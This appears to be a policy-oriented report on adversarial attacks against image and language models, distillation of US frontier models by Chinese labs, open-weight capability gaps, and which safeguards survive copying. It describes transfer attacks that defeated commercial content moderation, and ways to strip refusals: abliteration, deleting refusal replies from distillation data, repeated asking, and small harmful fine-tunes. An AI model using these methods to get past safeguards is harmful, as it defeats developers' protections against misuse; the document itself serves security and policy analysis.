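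*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed that examples made on a surrogate model could also fool image classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. Each company offered a service that automatically trained a model on a customer's data. The researchers uploaded images of handwritten digits, and each service gave them a classifier that they could query but not inspect. They then attacked each classifier using only the label it gave to each image.

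The researchers built one surrogate for the MetaMind classifier starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. Over six rounds, a program generated variations of these digits and the researchers had the target label them, which took about 6,400 queries. The surrogate classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the target. Yet the target misclassified 78.7% of the images altered to fool the surrogate. With a surrogate that started from 150 standard test images, this rose to 84.2%. For the attack to work, a surrogate's boundaries between digits only had to be in roughly the same places as the target's.

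The Amazon and Google classifiers misread about 8% of unaltered digits. The table shows the percentage of altered digits they misread when the surrogate was a simple logistic regression model.

| Queries used to train the surrogate | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| **800** | 96.2% | 88.9% |
| **2,000, with a better way of choosing queries** | 95.8% | 97.7% |
| **6,400** | 96.4% | 92.1% |

These were easy targets. The alterations changed pixels by up to 30% of the full brightness range, which is visible, although people could still read the digits. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) also points out that the Google service was not the company's ready-made image-recognition product, which Google had trained on large amounts of its own data. The experiment showed that hiding a model's design gives little protection, but not that 800 queries would defeat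 a large commercial product.

### Why a failure carries over

A simplified example shows why an input that fools one model often fools another. Suppose three models, including the attacker's surrogate, decide whether a picture shows a tank by multiplying the brightness of three pixels by weights and adding up the results. A high total means "tank". To lower the surrogate's total, the attacker darkens the first and third pixels by 0.1 and brightens the second by 0.1.

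| | Weights | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|
| **Surrogate** | 3, −2, 1 | −0.6 |
| **Model A** | 2, −1, 1 | −0.4 |
| **Model B** | −1, 2, 3 | 0 |

Model A responds to each pixel in the same direction as the surrogate, so the alteration lowers model A's total too. In model B, the effects cancel out. Real pictures have many thousands of pixels, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect.

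Similarity also matters for neural networks, though they are more complicated. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared models with varying degrees of similarity in how they arranged features internally. Adversarial examples transferred between the most similar models 98% of the time, compared with 33% for partly similar models and 5% for dissimilar ones. Models with different designs can still be similar in this sense if they learn from similar data. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), a companion to the experiments on Amazon and Google, found that adversarial examples transferred even between models that used different learning techniques, such as neural networks and decision trees.

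Attackers of current models may not need to query the target to prepare an attack. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used three open versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, as surrogates. The researchers altered pictures to make the surrogates match them with a different scene, then gave the pictures to ten commercial models. On average, 77.1% of the pictures made a model describe something close to the chosen scene. The rate was 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude 4.6 and 80.9% for Gemini 3.1. An earlier method with the same three surrogates averaged only 36.2%, so most of the recent progress came from a better search for effective alterations.

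The researchers had a language model score the resemblance, so the exact rates depend on where they set the threshold for "close". The rates also depend on how much an attacker may alter the picture. Nie and colleagues changed no pixel by more than about 6% of the brightness range. Halving that limit cut the average rate for six of the models from 81.4% to 47.7%.

Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably protect it. With GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with extensive reasoning, probably because the model was reasoning about a scene it had already misread. The alterations also weakened content moderation. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of unsafe pictures before the researchers altered them and 9.1% afterwards, while Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

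Some failures carry over to other models much less easily. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that pictures designed to get past one model's refusals generally fail on other models, while text designed for the same purpose can work on several. The text worked best on models built from the same language model as the original target. According to the paper, text carries over better because all these models read it in the same form, whereas a picture reaches the language model as internal signals that each model arranges differently. Nie and colleagues instead changed what a picture seemed to show, which different models probably represent in more similar ways than they represent a refusal.

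### Judging a model by its training data

An opponent who obtains a model's training data can build a surrogate without access to the model. In August 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found a Chinese dataset called Zhousidun ("Zeus's Shield") on a public website for sharing training images. The name is a Chinese term for Aegis, the US Navy's air and missile defence system. The dataset contained 608 images, mostly of American Arleigh Burke-class destroyers, with some Japanese, South Korean and other allied ships. Someone had drawn boxes around the ships' radars and missile launchers, whereas most research on ship detection labels whole ships.

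In *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) used the dataset to estimate what a model trained on it could do. They trained YOLOv8, a later relative of the program reported in Russia's V2U drone, on 557 of the images and tested it on the other 51. Because these 51 came from the same collection, they also built a 3D computer model of a destroyer at sea and tested the detector on pictures of it from many angles.

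In the table, recall is the share of radars and launchers that the detector found, and precision is the share of its detections that were correct. Mean average precision combines the two into a score from 0 to 1.

| Test images | Mean average precision | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The dataset's own test images** | 0.926 | Not given | Not given |
| **Simulated ship, all angles** | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
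| **Simulated ship, from the side and above** | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| **Simulated ship, from almost directly overhead** | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.92 |

At the overhead angles typical of satellite images, the detector would find about 18 of every 100 radars and launchers and raise one or two false alarms. A navy could infer that such a model would usually miss these parts in satellite images but that its detections would be worth taking seriously. Gupta and colleagues thought no military was likely to use a detector this weak. They expected that adding a small number of real images could greatly improve it, but did not test this.

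Gupta and colleagues did not have a Chinese model to compare with theirs, and nobody has shown that one exists. The account that published the dataset appeared to belong to ShanghaiTech University, but they acknowledge that a student could have made the dataset to impress employers. The pictures came from media and military websites and Google Earth, so they reveal little about the Chinese navy's own cameras. The website hosting the dataset had also squeezed the pictures into squares, which distorted the ships' shapes.

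The choice of YOLOv8 was also a guess. Gupta and colleagues chose it because it is popular and runs on small drones, but they note that newer designs score at least 17% higher on a standard test. Part of the drop in performance may come from the difference between photographs and computer graphics. The results are therefore best read as a rough minimum for what someone could do with these images and ordinary tools.

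### What changes outside the laboratory

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues asked whether an enemy could exploit such failures in war in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study for the US research organisation RAND. In the laboratory, they first attacked a small image classifier that was 73% accurate on ordinary images. An attacker who knew everything about the classifier cut its accuracy to 8%, while one who had to collect separate data and guessed the design wrongly still cut it to 18%. Keeping the model secret therefore preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy, though both sides drew their images from the same public collection, which made the attack easier.

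The team then drove a Jeep through the desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They designed colourful patches to confuse three detectors whose workings they knew completely. When they added the patches to images digitally, the detectors found almost nothing. Printed patches on the Jeep worked only up to a height of about 100 feet, because the camera could not capture the pattern clearly from higher up. The team estimated that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field.

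The study concluded that attacks meant to hide objects were less dangerous to the US military than academic research implied. The table lists the laboratory assumptions the study criticised, along with possible replies.

| Laboratory assumption | RAND's objection | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| **The attacker can edit the image file** | An enemy would first have to break into the military's network, where it could do worse damage | Customers of a hosted model send it image files themselves |
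| **The attacker knows the model** | Armed forces can keep its weights and training data secret | The surrogate in RAND's own test worked almost as well, and a captured drone may contain the model |
| **The attacker controls distance and angle** | The operator of the surveillance aircraft chooses both | An attack drone has to come close to its target |
| **The model sees one image** | Video gives it many more chances | Similar frames may produce the same error |
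| **The model uses one sensor** | Radar or intercepted radio signals could still reveal the target | Many cheap drones recognise targets with a camera alone |

Zhang and colleagues at RAND base their objection about video on a calculation. If a patch fooled the detector in 99% of frames, at 30 frames a second the detector would still recognise the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, which they considered enough to track it. They assumed that errors in successive frames are independent. But successive frames show the same patch from nearly the same position, so a patch could hide a vehicle for much longer than 3.3 seconds at a time.

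RAND also found that simple interference can work better than an adversarial example. A program that identified speakers by their voices was right 82% of the time on ordinary recordings. Adversarial noise designed to fool a different kind of speech program reduced its accuracy to 70%, and lowering the recordings' sampling rate reduced it to 32%. Adversarial examples are therefore less important in war, but an opponent still has to probe a model to learn which simple methods defeat it.

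The RAND study did not test decoys, which make a model report targets that aren't there, so its conclusion covers only part of what an opponent might try. A decoy does not have to hide anything, and enough false alarms could overwhelm the people who check them.

Later field tests of printed patches have had mixed results. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that a patch on a car's roof reduced a detector's confidence to 20–34% of its normal level. However, they had full knowledge of the detector, and placing patches around the car was the best arrangement in simulation but not outdoors. In *ARMOR* (2026), a printed patch cut an ordinary detector's confidence to 0.01, but the confidence of a detector trained to resist patches stayed at 0.75.

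Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, detected no effect from printed decals on models the decals were not designed for. The test could rule out only success rates above 13.3%, and their simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the result does not show that the decals failed. They also compared each decal with another object of the same size, because covering part of a vehicle with any pattern makes it harder to detect. Studies without this comparison may overstate the pattern's effect.

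### Updates and shared models

Updating a model can make an opponent's knowledge of it useless. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues at RAND put metal reflectors on vehicles to confuse a detector that used radar images. Mean average precision fell from 0.57 to 0.32, but retraining the detector on images of vehicles with reflectors raised it to 0.56. The researchers concluded that an attack works only once if the defender discovers it. Attacks are hard to discover because a model that misses a vehicle gives no sign of the error. RAND estimated that developing a fix would take days to weeks and distributing it hours, but could not estimate how long it would take to notice the attack.

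Suppose an opponent needs ten days to find a reliable failure. If the owner replaces the model every 30 days, the opponent can exploit the failure for up to 20 days. If the owner replaces it every week, the opponent has no time to exploit the failure unless it also affects the next version. Such overlap is quite likely when both versions come from the same base model. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that adversarial examples carried over more often between detectors that shared pre-training or a basic design. An update that only fine-tunes the same base model may therefore leave many old failures in place.

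Keeping spare models ready lowers their accuracy. RAND split the training data into thirds to train three separate models, so that the owner could replace one if an enemy stole it. Each model had less data to learn from, and its accuracy under attack was 10–12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

A failure is more useful to an opponent when many machines share it. Suppose each of 20 drones has a 10% chance of mistaking a decoy for a tank. If their errors are independent, about two will attack it. If they all run the same model and approach from the same direction, they may all make the same mistake.

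Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that armed forces take on a similar risk when they adapt commercial models, because their adversaries can study the same models. They recommend considering separate models for military use. This would deny opponents an easy way to practise, but Khlaaf and colleagues accept that a separate model would still make errors and could leak information through its answers. RAND's laboratory test suggests that opponents could still find some of those errors by using a surrogate.

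Using several different models would limit the damage from any one failure, but the models may share weaknesses. Developers often harden models by training them on adversarial examples. When Papernot and colleagues did this with sufficiently large alterations, only 1.3% of the examples from their surrogate still fooled the target. But *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that models hardened this way became sensitive to the same changes as one another, even when their designs differed. An opponent who got past one hardened model was then more likely to get past the others.

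## How far copying spreads capability

Scholars of international relations disagree about whether a country can catch up with a stronger rival by copying its weapons. The same question applies to AI models. A developer that trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model gains some of that model's abilities, but may still lack what it needs to keep up.

### Whether weapons have become harder to copy

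Many scholars believe that latecomers enjoy an "advantage of backwardness" because they can catch up quickly by using research the leading country paid for. Some add that global trade and better communications have made this easier. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that imitation has become harder. They claim that weapons have grown so much more complex since the late 19th century that the added difficulty outweighs the help from trade and communications.

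Andrea and Mauro Gilli explained their reasons in an interview with Gady of The Diplomat. Imitators now need a much more advanced industrial base than they did in the past. Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, so engineers and workers learn it by practice and never fully write it down. Stolen designs may be out of date, or may not explain how to produce a material or fit the parts together. A tiny impurity in a turbine blade or a cooling hole of slightly the wrong diameter can ruin the result. Even a perfect part may corrode too fast because of the metal next to it.

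Gilli and Gilli's two main cases are about a century apart. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, the most powerful warship of its day. China has tried to match American stealth fighters with its J-20 and, Gilli and Gilli argue, has fallen short. They chose China partly because its foreign investment, enormous trade and extensive spying programme should have made it an easy case for the opposing view. Mauro Gilli told Gady that China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

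These cases support the argument but can't prove it. Germany before 1914 and China today differ in many ways besides the complexity of what they copied, and jet engines are unusually difficult to make. The remarks about exploding engines are also several years old.

Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in *Correspondence* (2019), which appeared in the same journal and includes the Gillis' reply. According to Mauro Gilli, he and his co-author most often heard objections from political scientists, who held that a government with enough political will finds a way. He answered that some production techniques take many years to master, however much a country wants them. The Soviet Union kept up in the first half of the 20th century, when it copied the B-29 bomber, but by the 1970s its approach no longer worked.

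Gady also objected that a country may not need to match an expensive weapon if it can destroy it with a cheap one. An American aircraft carrier costs over $13 billion, while a long-range anti-ship missile costs at most a little over $1 million. Mauro Gilli called this a valid point but noted that China was also building carriers, fighters and submarines, which suggested that missiles alone were not enough.

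His view of drones has not held up. He told Gady that the debate about drone warfare had almost completely faded away, because reliable drones were hard to build and easy to counter. Cheap attack drones, including the American LUCAS, have since spread, which shows that a country can gain a lot by copying weapons that are far from the most advanced.

### What changes when the object is an AI model

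The table applies the Gillis' requirements to someone who has a model's weights and to someone who has only its answers.

| What an imitator of a weapon needs | With the model's weights | With only its answers |
|---|---|---|
| **A complete design** | The weights and architecture are enough | Not needed, since the student can have a different design |
| **Skilled production** | Not needed to duplicate the file | Needed to choose prompts, filter answers and train the student |
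| **Freedom from small errors** | The duplicate is exact | Training tolerates many errors |
| **An industrial base** | Chips to run the model | Chips to train the student and run it |
| **Skill in fitting the parts together** | Needed to connect the model to other systems | Needed to connect the model to other systems |

The biggest difference from copying a jet engine is that copying a model tolerates errors. An engine would not run if its maker got half the parts wrong, but the s1 student learned to solve hard mathematics problems from examples in which almost half the answers were wrong.

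A teacher's answers can also carry skill that nobody has written down. A student can learn from the good programs a teacher writes even if the people who built the teacher can't explain how it writes them. This weakens the argument from tacit knowledge, though copiers still need experience of their own. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, notes that a teacher's outputs sometimes unexpectedly make a student worse. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert adds that the developers of the leading fully open models have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model they wouldn't have expected.

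Training on a teacher's answers is also only the first step. Lambert describes the later stages as generating and filtering more data, then extensive reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the student has to produce its own attempts, which takes most of the computing power, and a rival's model cannot produce them for it.

Computing power is therefore the closest equivalent of the Gillis' industrial base. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Those two companies still used much more of their computing for experiments than for final training runs, so they had to do their own research despite borrowing from others. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power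 since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from IAPS, a think tank that favours government action against copying, points out that large-scale distillation itself requires substantial computing, so chip export controls limit it too.

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fits in the memory of 13 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. Serving millions of customers takes many more, but an intelligence agency that wants one working copy doesn't need them. A chip shortage therefore limits a country's ability to train a new model more than its ability to run an existing one.

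Fitting a model into an army takes longer than copying it. Mauro Gilli observed that military drones need communications and other support that most countries lack. The same is true of a model that analyses the drones' pictures, which needs cameras, data links, recent images and officers who know when to distrust it. Copying the model supplies none of these, but an army that already has them can add a model far more easily than it could add a stealth fighter.

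### How large the gap is now

The companies accused of copying often publish their models' weights, so comparing open-weight models with the best closed ones gives a rough idea of how far behind these companies are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open-weight model's score on a general index of AI ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier.

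The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so the result depends on the date of measurement. The measurement excludes closed models that companies have not released, so the true gap may be larger.

Other researchers have used different tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* presents Epoch AI's comparison for cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute made its own comparison in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and its American counterpart, CAISI, has also made one.

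| Source | Models | Ability tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raschka, December 2026** | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| **Raschka, December 2026** | Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model | General | 177 days |
| **Epoch AI, since January 2026** | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months on average |
| **Barry, October 2026** | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
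| **AISI, 2026** | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| **CAISI, April 2026** | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |

A model can be close to the leaders in some skills and far behind in others. When it was released, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the leading models on Raschka's general index. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly less capable than the newest leading models at cybersecurity.

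The measured gap also depends on the choice of questions. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones, but 8 to 10 months behind on those whose questions are secret. Developers can train a model for a test they have seen, and Interconnects reports that Chinese laboratories' approach to benchmarks makes their models look a little less far behind than they are. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also warn that some of Epoch's cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests. Gaps of three months on one index and seven on another may therefore both be right.

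What a gap means in practice depends on how fast the leaders are improving. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the length of task a model can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need. At that rate, a model that is m months behind can handle tasks shorter by a factor of

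2^(m/3.6).

A three-month lag shortens the tasks a model can complete by a factor of about 1.8, and a lag of six and a half months by about 3.5. If the leading model can complete nine-hour tasks half the time, a model three months behind can complete tasks of about five hours at the same rate, and one six and a half months behind can complete tasks of about two and a half hours. METR's tasks are mostly software, so the figures are only illustrative for other skills.

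Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), also using METR's data, estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed models, which can complete tasks only 1.74 times as long. The second figure assumes that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. If it doubled every 3.6 months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.3 times as long. Faster progress therefore widens the gap in capability even when followers stay the same number of months behind.

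### How much of the closeness is due to copying

Nobody has measured what share of a Chinese model's ability comes from American models. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, lists this share among the measurements that would be useful.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the online version of an October 2026 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), tracks the US lead over China on Epoch AI's general index. The lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and rose to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP, a US think tank, regards distillation as a serious threat, but it states that the narrower gap does not establish that distillation was the cause, because the scores can't separate the benefits of distillation from China's own engineering.

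These dates fit poorly with the idea that copying was the main cause. Most of the narrowing came before January 2025, while the US agencies date the copying campaigns from late 2024, and the lead then grew as the alleged copying continued. This evidence is weak, since earlier copying may have gone unnoticed and the lead might have grown even more without the later campaigns, but it suggests that something else also narrowed the lead.

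A small gap is not by itself a sign of copying. Meta, which had plenty of computing power, released Llama 3.1 in 2024. By Raschka's method, that model was 71 days behind the leaders at release, and R1 was 130 days behind.

Some researchers look for traces of the teacher in a finished model. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had leading models guess which company's model had written a story or article. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. But the guessers usually mistook Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT, which may be a result of distillation. The test measures writing style, however, and the ChatGPT copies of 2023 showed that a student can sound like its teacher without becoming as capable.

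A trace also does not show who did the copying. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined two models distilled from R1 and twelve that other developers had built from those two. All fourteen carried a measurable trace of R1 on both sets of test questions, so a developer can publish a model that resembles R1 without querying it. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) adds that real models may have several teachers, which may have learned from one another.

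Epoch AI's essay comes closest to separating the causes. It considers three ways a company with a tenth of its rivals' computing power could keep up: inventing better methods, reproducing its rivals' methods, and training on their outputs.

Richer companies probably have an advantage in inventing better methods, because they can afford more experiments and higher salaries. But other developers can reproduce those methods quickly. A small academic team nearly matched AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Much of the help comes from knowing that something can be done, which requires no access to the rival's model. Richer companies also borrow methods, particularly from poorer ones that publish their work.

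Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, helps the poorer company more. The essay's guess is that it can reduce the computing needed for a broadly capable model by a factor of several, but less than ten. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an American open model trained partly by distillation. It outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though other improvements presumably account for part of that. Another is GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI distilled from GPT-5. People comparing the two preferred the full model's answers only about 56% of the time, although small models like this often do worse on factual questions.

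If, to take a made-up figure, distillation cut the necessary computing to a quarter, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power would still need 2.5 times as much as it had. Epoch AI calls its own evidence patchy. The saving can be far larger for a single skill such as mathematics, which may explain why some student models do better on particular tests than in general use.

Researchers who know distillation well disagree about its importance. Cheung, who reviewed Chinese papers on the subject, considers it essential to the rise of Chinese AI. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. The documents show how widespread and deliberate the practice is, but not how much it has improved Chinese models.

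On the other side, Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that training on a leading model's answers is an efficient way to get a student model reasoning, but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress. Lambert estimated in his newsletter that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens in the campaigns reported in February. That is far more than the 20 billion in the equivalent dataset for Olmo 3, which he helped to build, and could meaningfully improve a model. He still did not consider distillation crucial, and doubted that anyone could express its effect as a number of months.

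In his later article, Lambert expects the effect to shrink as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. He thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a new field, such as advanced physics, where it has no good examples of its own.

Interconnected, a technology newsletter, predicts that ending distillation would temporarily set back some Chinese laboratories, and would hurt independent ones more than large technology companies that have data from their own products. A lasting block on access would test this prediction, although a worsening chip shortage could widen the gap at the same time.

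tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, want to know what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into what comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and what comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other routes. A follower that depends mainly on the leader's outputs would slow down too, whereas one with mostly homegrown abilities would catch up. Both could be three months behind today.

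The evidence suggests that copying has made it cheaper for Chinese companies to stay close to the leaders, but it does not suggest that copying explains most of their progress.

### Spread through published weights

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer control who uses them. Its licence may forbid some uses, but the company cannot see what people ask the model or cut off their access. If the model gained some of its skill by training on an American model's outputs, that skill also reaches people who never had access to the American model.

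Armed forces are among the users. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford cites an October 2025 Jamestown Foundation report that found procurement documents in which the Chinese military asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. According to a February 2026 CSIS analysis he also cites, Russian military developers are adapting Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese models for the war in Ukraine. They run the models on computers with no outside connection and use them to process intelligence and analyse reconnaissance.

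Nobody has traced a particular skill from an American model, through a Chinese student model, to a military user. SCSP finds documented state use or research for DeepSeek and Qwen but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot, and notes that its diagram of the route does not describe a proven chain for every model. The evidence for military use is much stronger than the evidence that the abilities came from American models.

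A model that is months behind the best models can still be dangerous. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a set of security patches for Firefox that had not yet reached users. The model worked out which flaws the patches fixed and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. To be dangerous, it only needed to do this before users installed the patches, and a better closed model elsewhere would not have protected them.

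Published weights benefit American companies too. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models. Some of the skill that Chinese companies took from American models may therefore have returned to the United States.

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* that commercial models already spread military capability, whether or not anyone copies them. Policymakers have focused on the possibility that AI will help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and target selection. Commercial models learn from large amounts of personal data, and a model that can connect names, places and habits can help find a person to attack as well as a person to advertise to. The researchers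 see no reliable way to stop commercial models from contributing to such uses. They therefore think that rules based on a model's training computation or the release of its weights miss much of the problem, and that it may be necessary to keep personal data out of commercial models altogether.

The argument is strongest for sorting and connecting information, which a general model does well without special training. It is weaker for the whole process of finding and striking a target, which also requires current surveillance, weapons and people to direct them. A commercial model offers little to an adversary that lacks these resources, but one that has them, as Russia and China do, may need only the software.

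## Which safety properties survive copying

A copied model can have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Which safeguards it keeps depends on where they were implemented and on whether the copier took the weights or only collected the model's answers.

### Where safeguards reside

Some safeguards are in the weights. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and they may keep dangerous material out of its training data or try to remove dangerous knowledge after training. Other safeguards are separate programs around the model, such as a filter that blocks a request before the model reads it. The rest depend on the operator, who can monitor accounts, ban customers, update the model or withdraw it.

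| Safeguard | Where it resides | If someone takes the weights | If someone trains a student on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained refusals** | Weights | They come with the file, but the thief can remove them | They pass on only if the training answers include them |
| **Missing knowledge** | Weights | It stays missing until someone adds it, but merely suppressed knowledge can return | The teacher can't supply it, but the student may already have it |
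| **Filters** | Around the model | They don't come with the file | They don't pass on, but they limit which answers the copier can collect |
| **Monitoring and bans** | Operator | They have no effect on the copy | They can interrupt the collection but have no effect on the student |
| **Updates and withdrawal** | Operator | They have no effect on the copy | They have no effect on the student |

Publishing a model's weights has the same effect on these safeguards as theft because, as AISI notes, monitoring, filters and bans require control over access. One example is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026. Journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Of these measures, only the effects of the training are in the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly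 as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after it published the weights.

Sometimes a user can get past a trained refusal just by asking again. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's cybersecurity tasks, a few repeat attempts were enough. If a model refuses a request with probability r on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one answer in n attempts is

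1 − rⁿ.

A model that refuses a request 80% of the time has an 89% chance of answering at least once in ten attempts. The operator of a hosted model could notice the repeated requests and close the account, but no operator is watching when the model runs on a private computer.

Besides fine-tuning, someone who has the weights can remove refusals with a technique called abliteration. A model represents a prompt internally as long lists of numbers, and in many models, one pattern in these numbers distinguishes the prompts that the model refuses. Suppose a toy model has two internal numbers, and harmful prompts produce (3, 1) while harmless ones produce (0, 1). If someone edits the weights so that the first number is always 0, the later layers can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt, and the model answers both.

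### Why a student need not learn to refuse

If the copier never asks the teacher a harmful question, the training answers include no refusals of such questions, so the training doesn't reward the student for refusing them. For example, a copier who wants mathematical skill sends harmless mathematics problems.

If some prompts do produce refusals, the copier can delete those replies. If 500 of 100,000 replies were refusals, a search for phrases like "I can't help with that" would find most of them in seconds. Even a copier with no interest in misuse has a reason to delete refusals, because they don't help the student model learn the task.

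Refusals still limit what a copier can take. If the teacher won't explain how to make a nerve agent, the student can't learn it from the teacher's answers. This protects specific facts better than general skills. A student that has learned to find and repair software flaws from thousands of innocent answers can use the same skill to attack software. The teacher would have refused to help with the attack, but those answers didn't teach the student to refuse.

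Whether the student refuses requests also depends on the model the copier starts with. A model fresh from pre-training has had no refusal training, so the student will have none unless the copier adds it. Many copiers instead start with a model whose developer has already taught it to refuse, but further training can weaken those refusals.

### Refusals before and after training

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, was enough to break its refusals. Harmless, widely used training data also weakened refusals, though less. This happened both with Alpaca, whose answers were written by an OpenAI model, and with Dolly, whose answers were written by people, so the damage doesn't depend on having a model as the teacher.

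Training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals because every example shows a request followed by a helpful answer. The training rewards compliance thousands of times and never rewards refusal.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested distillation on student models that already refused harmful requests. The students learned from a teacher model's answers to harmless instructions. In several model families, they became better at the tasks but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The size of this safety loss depended in part on the prompt template, the fixed text that software puts around a user's message before the model reads it. Some of the loss therefore comes from a formatting choice that a copier may make without considering safety.

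All these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The paper predicts similar damage when a copier adjusts all the weights, though perhaps of a different size. It does not establish what happens with programming, mathematics and reasoning, the skills that most of the reported copying campaigns targeted.

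Training meant to make a student model safer can make it less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained students on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to help them resist jailbreaks in several languages. Jailbreaks worked on o1-mini only 3.1% of the time, but they worked on the students more often after training than before.

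The paper suggests that distillation magnified the teacher's small weaknesses and eroded some of the students' earlier safety training. The loss of safety training is the simpler explanation, since training on human-written data, with no faulty teacher, can have the same effect. In either case, a copier can't assume the student will be as safe as its teacher, even if the training data includes a safe teacher's refusals.

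### Government tests of Chinese models

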